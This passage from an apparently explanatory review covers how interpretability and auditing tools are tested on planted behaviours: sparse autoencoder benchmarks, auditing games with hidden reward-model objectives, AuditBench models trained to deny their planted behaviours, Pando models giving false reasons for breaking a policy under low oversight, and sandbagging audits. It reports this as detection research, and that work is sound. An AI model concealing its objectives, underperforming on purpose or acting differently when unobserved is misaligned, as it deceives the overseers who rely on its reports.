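The benchmark uses two recovery scores. The first, matched cosine similarity, pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the similarities of the pairs. Suppose latent 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with feature A and 0.7 with feature B, while latent 2 has similarities of 0.2 and 0.6. If both features could be matched to latent 1, the average would be 0.8. Because each feature must have its own latent, the best pairing is latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B, which gives (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

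The second score asks whether a latent is active at the right times. It combines precision, here the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a feature appears 160 times and a latent is active 100 times, 80 of them when the feature is present, the latent has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62. In Cui and colleagues' example, the directions would get a perfect cosine score, but the vanished feature would lower recall.

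The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but their success shows that the activations contained the information needed to identify these features.

Another design, Matching Pursuit, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. It picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, making their directions overlap more, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected. Matching Pursuit explained more, but both of its recovery scores fell. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction, which nobody could have established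 on a real model.

Several patterns known from real models also appear in the benchmark:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well at identifying concepts despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
- SAEs identify concepts less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

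This is better evidence of resemblance to real models than most synthetic tests can provide, but it is incomplete because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features real models have and how strongly those features are correlated.

The ranking of designs is less settled. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again recovered features best. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true features was 0.64, while Matryoshka came last at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best. Their comparison left out TopK but included BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which both beat Matryoshka in Korznikov and colleagues' test. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different similarity scores, so a design's place in either ranking may depend as much on the settings as on the design.

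### Checking the scores against known quality

Researchers use SAEBench, a suite of indirect scores, to choose between SAE designs for real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used synthetic activations to check whether these scores rise with true quality. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's activations and added a perfect one, which had the true feature directions and output the true feature activations. He then built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests.

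Sparse probing accuracy tracked matched cosine similarity fairly well. When the classifier could use 16 latents, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the concepts tested. But accuracy soon nears its maximum. On single features, it was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, though their matched similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Spurious correlation removal did much worse. In this test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of 10 latents, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, the correlation between score and matched similarity was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. A related test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the latents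 for one category leaves other categories unaffected. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with matched similarity (−0.03).

Synthetic data alone would be weak support for this verdict, but Chanin also followed SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents, both of the failed scores fell as training went on. Taken at face value, they would favour an SAE that had hardly been trained. He recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

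Two other popular scores, automatic descriptions of latents and causal editing, only work on real language, so Chanin could not check them against synthetic features. The random baselines are better evidence for these scores, and they give little reason to trust the descriptions.

### What if real activations are not sums of features?

All of these synthetic tests assume that an activation is a sum of a few features, each with its own fixed direction. Some features that researchers have found in real models don't seem to fit, such as circular ones that need more than one direction. If the assumption is wrong, a perfect score on synthetic data could be very weak evidence that a tool works on real models.

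Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs are designed around this assumption. When SAEs fail on real models, defenders often say that the assumption may not hold exactly. In SynthSAEBench it holds by construction, and the SAEs still make mistakes, so at least part of the problem must lie in their design or training.

The reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that SAEs must do even worse on real models, because a synthetic test can be easier in one respect and harder in another. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make recovery more difficult, but their data had 20 features active at a time in 100 dimensions, a much denser mixture than SynthSAEBench's 34 in 768. Real features might also have structure that makes recovery easier but that nobody has thought to include in a synthetic test.

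However, results from ordinary models are consistent with the failures in synthetic tests. Mueller and colleagues tested whether tools could find the part of a model's activations that carries a particular variable in a task. SAE features were no better than the model's own neurons, and a method that learned from labelled examples did best. The successes in synthetic tests have carried over less well. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the simplest synthetic setting, but on Gemma-2-2B its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one.

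## Do auditing tools find behaviours planted in language models?

Auditing tools can find many planted behaviours, but their success rate depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour and how the auditor uses the tool. So far, better prompting has usually helped auditors more than reading the model's internals. Auditing is harder than automated circuit-finding because the auditor isn't given a list of possible answers.

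### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model and challenged four teams to find it, a test they called an auditing game. The teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model.

The planted objective was to give whatever answers reward models score highly, even if users would not want them. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters, and it can make systematic mistakes.

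In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers planted biases in a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained the model on a corpus that included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. If the model also showed any of the other five, it was probably applying information from the documents rather than repeating behaviour it had practised.

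The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this game depended crucially on the training data. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by retrieving incriminating documents, which would be less useful if no particular documents had caused the problem.

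The game could not produce a success rate because it used only one model, and the teams could not play again once they knew the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make such tests repeatable. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but gives other users ordinary feedback. Another presents hardcoded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by transcript distillation and by training on synthetic documents. They then used two methods to train each resulting model not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

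Many audits would have been too easy if the models had not been trained against confessing. In the first release of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of test prompts when the behaviours had been planted with synthetic documents, and on about 9% when they had been planted with conversations. They therefore used an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the replies to remove them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the target model on the rewritten replies, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised the original confessions. After KTO, the confession rates were about 2% for the models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations.

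Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations of an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every configuration, the agent could chat with the target model and add to the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Twelve of the configurations also gave it an extra tool. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then submitted up to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any guess captured the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

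Seven of the extra tools were black-box. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of these three also had a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent receives all the results. The seventh tool, Petri, is an automated auditor whose reports the agent could read.

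| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adds a direction to the target's activations that should make its replies more honest. A second steering tool used a direction derived from reply openings that tend to draw out confessions. The other white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder; the logit lens, which shows the words the model would be most likely to predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

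These five tools helped with only one group of models. For models planted with synthetic documents and trained against confession by SFT, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and then by SFT, average success was about the same with the tools (34.4%) as without them (33.5%). When models were trained with KTO instead of SFT, the tools lowered average success by 3.5 points for those planted with synthetic documents and by 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

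The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, was also uneven. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the synthetic-document models trained by SFT and 82.6% on those trained by KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. The planting method may explain this gap, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar text when it continues a document. On conversation-trained models with KTO, the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

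Some tools still made a large difference to some audits. One target expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion. The autoencoder listed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. For the target that flattered Anthropic researchers, scaffolded user sampling worked best. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to the behaviour.

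### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, a model read a tool's output and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

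Agents often underuse good tools or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours in synthetic-document models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents that could prefill the target's reply often began it with words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

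A noisy tool can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those instead. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised.

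The last reason is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it is evidence of. For the target that hardcoded answers, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The judge had been given the answer, so it could identify the feature as relevant. The agent missed the connection, and its questions were about puzzles and code in general. A tool's score with such a judge is therefore likely to overstate how useful the tool is to an auditor who doesn't know the answer.

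A tool may also perform poorly because of how it was built. The honesty direction in AuditBench came from a single pair of contrasting examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an honesty-steering tool with a different steering method and a new set of contrasting examples on the synthetic-document models. Agents with this tool found the behaviour in roughly 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. So honesty steering can help on these models, although they were the easier half of the benchmark.

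### Pando and models that explain themselves

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to avoid the elicitation confounder, in which a white-box tool gets credit for finding something the model would have output if prompted. To do this, they controlled what each of their 720 models would output about its hidden decision rule.

Suppose a model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its real rule depends on low oversight, disabled logging and an estimated risk above 70. The researchers trained some models to give the true reasons after each answer. They trained others to give confident false reasons, based on a rule that used entirely different input fields, such as the user's trust score and the complexity of the request. The rest learned only to answer yes or no. The researchers trained 20 models for each of the 36 combinations of three scenarios, four decision tree sizes and three kinds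 of explanation (true, false or none).

The auditor saw a model's answers to ten random inputs and, in most configurations, the output of one tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 further inputs. To obtain the model's own explanation, Zhong and colleagues started its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. They gave this explanation only to the auditor that was testing it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two points.

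| Information added to the ten answers | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

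Gradients measure how much a small change in each field shifts the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching, a related method, gives each field a relevance score. When models gave true reasons, relevance patching improved accuracy by 6.4 points, less than the 8.8 points gained by asking the model. When models gave false reasons, asking lowered accuracy by about two points, while relevance patching still helped. No white-box tool outside the gradient family reliably beat the ten answers alone.

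Gradient methods were better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the complete rule. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, a much larger gain than in accuracy. To recover the complete rule, the auditor also needed the thresholds, and a tree that uses three fields has seven decision points. With four fields, relevance patching reached only 60.8% accuracy. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored between 50% and 60%, because the less common answer made up at least 40% of each tree's outcomes.

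To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the variation in the scores each tool gave to the fields in 80 models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation with relevance patching, but only about 2% with the logit lens, where 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly showed that the model represented a field such as "colour", whether or not colour affected the decision.

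Gradients gave only a modest gain over a simple program that Zhong and colleagues ran without access to the model's internals. The program took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, nearly as much as relevance patching. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped almost as much as access to the model's internals, though a real auditor would seldom know that form.

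Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try to improve the auditor. The agent ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours, for about $600, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did poorly in both AuditBench and Pando, so their weakness probably isn't limited to one kind of planted behaviour. The success of gradients in Pando may not carry over as easily to ordinary models, because Pando's inputs have ten labelled fields and an auditor of an ordinary model would not have such a short list of places to look.

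### Tools that describe activations in words

Natural language autoencoders turn activations into text that an auditor can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two modified copies of the target model, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and the finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. However, training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the descriptions often include false details about the text the target model was processing.

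The researchers therefore needed a case with a known answer, and they returned to the model from the 2025 game. They trained the autoencoder on generic text without the synthetic Oxford documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it was unfamiliar with the paper on the original game. To win, it had to discover that the target had learned that its odd behaviours exploited known errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

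In a typical successful audit, the auditor prompted the target into an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read descriptions of the target's activations. Some of these described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often those for the marker that opens the target's turn.

This is good evidence that the tool can reveal a planted objective without the training data, but two aspects of the test made success more likely. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The synthetic documents had also given the target an explicit account of its objective,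 and some descriptions named the Oxford study. An objective that arose without such documents might be harder to describe.

The copy that writes the descriptions started with the target's weights, so it already contained the planted knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training drew this knowledge out. This does not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective, but it weakens the inference that a description reflects the particular activation it is supposed to describe.

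Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used planted behaviours to train a tool as well as to test it. They fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each model describe its own behaviour when asked. Agents with this adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in the benchmark's first release. However, models with the adapter often report behaviours they do not have.

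Researchers using the adapter elicited admissions of 16 of the 52 biases from an open replica of the 2025 game's model, compared with 2 when they questioned it without the adapter. The adapter never revealed the objective behind the biases. Natural language autoencoders helped auditors find the objective but did not significantly increase the number of biases they found. Whether a tool succeeds on this model therefore depends on whether success means finding the objective or the behaviours that follow from it.

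### What counts as finding the plant

An AuditBench run is easier to win with ten guesses. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one would be right in about 40% of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The agent is also told that there is a planted behaviour to find, and is encouraged to submit nearly as many guesses as the limit allows. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten guesses, and they might all be wrong.

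The model that judges the guesses needs a standard for how close a guess must be to count as correct. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed theirs to reject vague or general descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted an existing grader because it gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs, and then left it unchanged for all the runs. This seems a reasonable correction, but 22 reports are few, and the change favoured the kind of tool they were testing. Pando's main score needs no such judge because the auditor's predictions can be checked directly against the model's answers.

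Average scores also depend on which behaviours the testers chose. Across the four models planted with excessive deference to users, agents with Petri succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. For concern about animal welfare, they succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Petri did worse overall, but it could have outperformed chat alone on a benchmark with more behaviours like deference. Running each audit 16 times makes the result for each model more precise, but it doesn't make the 14 behaviours more representative.

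Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the models that appear in their results, including six of the 14 in the only group where white-box tools helped on average. The sceptic about AI regulation was one of the 12. This overlap may have made the tools look more effective than they are, but it can't fully explain why they helped in that group, because the other six models used for adjustment were in a group where white-box tools made almost no difference.

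Failing to find a behaviour counts against a tool only if the model actually has that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that their Llama models showed the planted behaviours more often than the original model did. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. The confidence interval for the increase over the original model also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed. Those that failed included the models meant to show flattery, deference to users and secret loyalty to Russia.

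Kane and colleagues tested their own tool on the seven models that passed. They fine-tuned a small share of each model's adjustable weights on examples related to the suspected behaviour, and found that these models learned the behaviour more readily than the original model did. The method worked on all seven, but an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it.

Testers can also plant a behaviour by accident. After the first release of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that about 11% of the KTO training pairs rewarded the model for writing a user's message instead of its own. As a result, some models finished a reply and then invented the user's next message, which happened in about 20% of sampled audit transcripts. An auditor who correctly reported this would have lost the auditing game. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated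 every experiment. They did not remove odd behaviours that Llama already had, so an auditor can still lose by reporting a real problem that nobody planted.

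## What do models with nothing planted show about false alarms?

A tool that reported a hidden loyalty in every model would find every planted loyalty, but it would be useless. Detecting this flaw requires testing the tool on blanks, which are models with nothing planted in them. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report don't show how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a blank.

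### Sensitivity, false alarms and predictive value

A tool's sensitivity is the share of planted items it finds, and its false-alarm rate is the share of models with nothing planted that it flags. Its predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true. People who use the tool on real models care most about predictive value, which depends on both rates and on how common the problem is.

Suppose a tool examines 56 models with a planted behaviour and 56 blanks, and flags 28 of the planted models and 3 of the blanks. Its sensitivity is 50% and its false-alarm rate is about 5.4%. Of its 31 alarms, 28 are true, or 90%, but that share depends on half of the tested models having a plant. If only 2% of real models have a behaviour of this kind, then 200 out of 10,000 have it. At the same rates, the tool flags 100 of those 200 and about 525 of the other 9,800, so only about 16% of its alarms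 are true.

If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of models with the problem, then

predictive value = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

In the example, finding every plant would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 28%. If sensitivity stayed as it is, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be true. The absence of an alarm isn't very informative either, since it lowers the probability that a model has the behaviour from 2% to about 1.1%.

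Planting can supply s, and blanks can supply f. Neither can supply p, because the researchers decide how many models get a plant.

### The dead salmon

The most famous blank in neuroscience is a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a change in signal while a photograph was shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the test at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

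At that threshold, a voxel with no real response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so about 8 of the 8,064 should pass. Neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, partly because standard processing smooths the image, so false alarms can form clusters that look like active regions. When the researchers used two standard corrections for testing many voxels at once, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds.

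The corrections were already available in all the major software packages, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues later found that 74% of 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had done so.

A dead salmon is an easy test for false alarms because its scan has none of the noise that breathing and movement add to scans of living people. The false alarm is therefore stronger evidence against the uncorrected analysis. Finding nothing in the fish would not have ruled out false alarms in people.

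### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The counterpart of the fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

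One of its own experiments uses BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer. They then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe on the trained model was not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer, although its advantage grew in the later layers.

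A probe can succeed on a random network because random weights still turn different words into different activations. With enough labelled reviews, the probe can learn which activations go with praise. Its accuracy shows that the sentence contains clues to its sentiment, but not whether BERT learned to work the sentiment out.

The random copies are an example of a null model, a version of the network that lacks whatever the explanation is supposed to describe. If a researcher tests B null models and k of them score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

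p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 100 null models match the real one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. If none of 20 match it, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so as few as 20 null models can be enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

The choice of null model determines what the test can show. In another experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time they kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the last random layer explained about 38%. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than that, which is evidence that those layers add something to the word vectors. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would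 have credited its layers with information already in the word vectors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests a "low bar" and proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will score errors. If q is a question and D measures the difference between two answers, the error of an explanation e is

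L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

Researchers would report this error with its uncertainty and compare the result with null models. They would also check whether several different explanations fit equally well, which a comparison with null models can miss. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit gives the right output when the other is switched off, so a search for the smallest circuit could report either one with a perfect score. To see that both matter, a researcher can set A to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered.

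This is sound advice for testing a claim. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses.

### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

Researchers had started using random networks this way years earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

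In their first test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. If a method gave this network much the same maps as one trained on the correct labels, the maps could not be explaining how images relate to their labels.

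Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the map soon stopped showing which pixels counted for the decision and which counted against it.

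A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that methods that don't modify gradients respond to random weights, but that this depends on how the weights are randomised.

The verdict on guided backpropagation is less certain. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may well do the same. They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image, and guided backpropagation passed on these. In one task, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random network.

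Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. A method that outputs noise gets an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomisation are unrelated. A faithful method may score worse, because randomising the upper layers leaves the trained lower layers intact. Anything those lower layers filter out should be unimportant in both maps, so the maps stay partly similar. They also blurred parts of images and measured how the classifier's output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes better than the gradient methods that had scored higher on the randomisation test.

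Both critiques accept that a tool for debugging a model has to depend on the model. The randomisation test is still useful for catching tools that don't, provided the task's correct answers differ between the random and trained networks. It is a poor way to choose between tools that pass.

### Blanks that match the plants

A random network is a very unusual control because it lacks everything that training produces. To estimate a tool's false-alarm rate, researchers need trained models that differ from the planted ones only in having nothing planted.

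In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made this comparison with classifiers that estimate age from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag. They counted a network as relying on it if adding the tag to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. The blanks were networks for which this happened less than 10% of the time.

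They then ran both kinds of network on X-rays with the tag and compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

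Guided backpropagation is clearly the best method on the planted networks alone, but it also highlights the tag most strongly in networks that ignore it. Integrated gradients separates the two kinds of network about equally well, with fewer signs of a false alarm. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explanation methods and proposes a way to compare different types by how well they reveal spurious signals the user doesn't know about.

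To measure false alarms in language models, researchers need comparison models that were fine-tuned in the same way but without the planted behaviour. Suppose a tool responds to any recent fine-tuning, and researchers test it on 56 fine-tuned models with planted behaviours and 56 untouched copies of the original. It would score perfectly by flagging all the fine-tuned models and none of the copies, but it would also flag any model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, such as writing better recipes. This worry is realistic because Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that simple interpretability techniques can reveal the fine-tuning data of some models trained on synthetic documents.

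To make a matched blank for one of AuditBench's document-trained models, researchers would start from the same Llama model, train it on 40,000 similar documents that described ordinary behaviour, and then give it the same training against confession. The last step is awkward because the blank has no planted behaviour to confess, but researchers could still train it on similar denials. Without that step, a tool could tell blanks from models with planted behaviour by how they respond to accusations.

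Even a well-matched blank keeps any odd behaviour the original model had, so researchers have to check how the blank behaves before they count an alarm as false.

Models with nothing planted can also be deliberately confusing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. In the first phase of the main game, the auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The researchers say that ten models in total are too few to estimate detection rates.

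### How many blanks are enough?

If a tool's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent blanks is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 56 blanks without an alarm, the limit is about 3/56, or 5.4%. That is the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, so even if a tool raises no alarms on 56 blanks, as few as 16% of its alarms could be true. Researchers would need about 300 blanks without an alarm to show that at least half of the tool's alarms would be true.

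The tool in the example flagged 3 of its 56 blanks. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 15%, so its predictive value could be from about 6% to 48%, even if its sensitivity is exactly 50%.

These calculations assume that each model is a separate trial. AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways in the same base model. If a tool that finds a behaviour in one version always finds it in the other three, the 56 results are worth no more than 14. In general, with m versions of each behaviour and a correlation of r between their results, n models are worth about

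n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With m = 4 and r = 0.5, 56 models are worth about 22. The margin of error around a success rate of 50% is 13 percentage points for 56 independent models, 21 for 22 and 26 for 14.

Blanks have the same problem if they all come from one base model. A tool that mistakes an ordinary Llama behavior for a secret loyalty may flag every blank made from Llama. Otherwise it may flag none of them, even if it would raise false alarms on other models. Drug laboratories guard against this by testing blanks from at least six sources, as ICH requires. Six would be a modest start for language models, because a tool that raised no alarm on blanks from six unrelated base models could still raise false alarms on up to 39% of others.

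## Are planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training?

Behaviours that researchers plant by narrow fine-tuning, the usual method, are probably easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning is a short training run on data about a single subject, and it leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model is processing something unrelated. Tools usually do worse when researchers instead mix examples of the same behaviour sparsely into the model's normal training data. However, several tools fail even on planted behaviours, and the comparison with natural behaviours is still indirect.

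### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, read these traces with a very simple method. They run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the plant. At each of the first five tokens, they take the fine-tuned model's activations in the middle layer, subtract the original model's, and average the result over all the texts. For token position j, this gives

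d(j) = average over texts of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)],

where h stands for the activations. Changes that depend on the particular text tend to average out. What remains is a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it is reading.

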